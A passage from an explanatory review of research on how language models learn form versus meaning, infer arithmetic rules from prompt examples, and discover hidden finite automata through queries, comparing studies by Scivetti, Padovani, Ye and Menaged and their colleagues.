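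The gap between form and meaning also appeared in the 36 models tested. Even the smallest models did well on tests of form, but nearly all those below about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on tests of meaning. A few models of around that size exceeded 90% on meaning. Models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters failed every test of meaning.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, found the reverse order. They trained small transformers on four kinds of English: speech to children, conversations between adults, Wikipedia, and the written part of the British National Corpus. To test verb meaning, they checked whether a model preferred "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" to the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit". To test grammar, they checked whether it preferred "The painter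 in front of the waiter enjoys" to "The painters in front of the waiter enjoys".

Verb meaning improved first for all four kinds of text. After one pass through the speech to children, the model scored almost 80% on verbs but less than 60% on grammar. Verbs stayed ahead of grammar longest for that corpus, and grammar soon caught up when the model was trained on the written texts.

The contradiction is partly due to differences in what the tests required. A model can reject "try" in the example because the word rarely occurs near "stool", so the test may require only rough information about the verb's meaning. "Let alone" is rare, and interpreting it requires a comparison along a scale. The grammar tests also differ. Agreement between "painter" and "enjoys" is difficult because "waiter" stands between them. Padovani and colleagues got broadly the same order with two other grammar tests, but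 caution that the result depends on how they measured grammar. Scivetti and colleagues likewise note that their tests of form and meaning draw on different parts of the language.

The studies also cover very different amounts of training. Padovani and colleagues trained their models on 10 million tokens up to 20 times, for a total of up to 200 million. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion. An event early in Pythia's training could therefore come later than the end of training in Padovani and colleagues' study.

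Neither study supports a general rule that models learn form before meaning, or the reverse. It is more useful to ask what learning a particular meaning depends on. Between successive versions of the Pythia model, gains in understanding "let alone" and related expressions had almost no correlation with gains on their form, but a moderate correlation (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations. Perhaps the model could interpret the expressions only once it knew enough about the scales they refer to. The correlation can't establish this, but researchers could use a testbed to remove the relevant facts from the training text and see whether the model learned the expression's meaning later.

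Padovani and colleagues altered their English corpora in a similar way. They shuffled the words within each sentence in one version and replaced words that occurred alongside the main verb in another. Shuffling hurt the learning of verb meanings more. For speech to children, accuracy was 92.9% with normal text and 13 points lower with shuffled text. They conclude that models rely on word order more than on which words accompany a verb. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because the replacements affected only 10% to 26% of the words. In a generated language, one could match the two changes much more closely.

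### Failures that depend on the model

Scivetti and colleagues' results also show that a claim of inability can quickly become outdated. An earlier study tested one model, with 125 million parameters and 100 million tokens of training data, on the meaning of "let alone", and the model failed. The study's test sentences included "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", which gives no reason to think the green crate is heavier. In Scivetti and colleagues' tests, larger models succeeded on clearer sentences. GPT-2 and BERT's failure on belief reports in Wu and colleagues' English test may likewise not extend to larger models or clearer test sentences.

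Ye and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between small and large models. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on sums of numbers up to 99, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some networks saw only correct sums. For others, the researchers mixed in prompts whose answers were all too high by 1 or by 2. These are the percentages of answers that fit the examples in the prompt:

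| Sums in the training data | Tested on correct sums | Tested on sums shifted by 1 | Tested on sums shifted by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 98.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Correct and shifted by 1 | 53.7 | 42.3 | 1.7 |
| Correct and shifted by 2 | 16.0 | 75.7 | 10.6 |

The large models inferred the shift from the prompt, but the small ones apparently didn't. In the second row, the scores for correct and shifted sums add up to 96%, as one would expect if the network ignored the examples and gave each answer about half the time. In the third row, the network did best on sums shifted by 1, even though it had never seen any. Ye and colleagues suggest that it averaged the two rules it had learned, so that where one rule gives 1+1=2 and the other gives 1+1=4, it answered 3.

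Large models can infer a new arithmetic rule from examples, but researchers who had only these small networks might have concluded that no transformer can. The networks' failure also doesn't show that every small transformer would fail. Lake and Baroni's small transformer learned to infer rules from a few examples, but it was trained on a different grammar in every episode, whereas the addition networks were trained on only one or two rules. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than size. Ye and colleagues, who describe their experiment as a small preliminary study, changed the number of layers and the proportions of the mixture without success.

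### Large models in a small world

Researchers can also give a large model a small artificial world to discover, which separates the effect of the world's size from the effect of the network's size. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, did this with hidden deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which accept some strings of symbols and reject others. A model could query whether the automaton accepted a particular string. It could also propose a complete automaton, and it then received either confirmation or a string that the proposal classified incorrectly.

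For example, one hidden automaton accepted every string of a's and b's that contains at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed that the automaton accepts nothing and received the counterexample `bba`. It then proposed that the automaton accepts everything and received `aaa`. Its third proposal was correct. L* and TTT, two classic algorithms for this problem, needed six and nine queries on the same automaton.

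Larger automata were much harder for the language models. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 15%. GPT 5.4, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning, and two other models that answered without it never succeeded on automata with four or more states. With eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25% of the time, while L* and TTT always succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro found an automaton of that size, it used about 46% more queries than TTT.

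Menaged and colleagues used other algorithms to find out why runs failed. If at least one algorithm could work out the automaton from the answers the model had collected, the model had enough evidence but failed to interpret it. Otherwise, it had asked the wrong questions. All the models failed in both ways, although poor questions accounted for a smaller share of the stronger models' failures. As a run went on, the models also more often asked questions whose answers followed from earlier answers. After about 60 steps, such questions made up roughly 20% of the queries from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most consistent model in this respect.

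The models might have read about L* and TTT in training, but no model's sequence of queries matched that of either algorithm on any automaton. In 92.5% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also proposed complete automata more often than the classic algorithms ever would.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, so the scores do not show the limit of what language models can do. The gap between GPT 5.4 without reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a claim about "large language models" would be unreliable if it were based on only one of them. The experiment also measures something different from the Karel and Othello studies. Those networks learned one set of rules over millions of examples, while these models had to discover new rules within a single conversation and keep track of the evidence. A model could fail at this task and still have learned much about the world from its training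 text.
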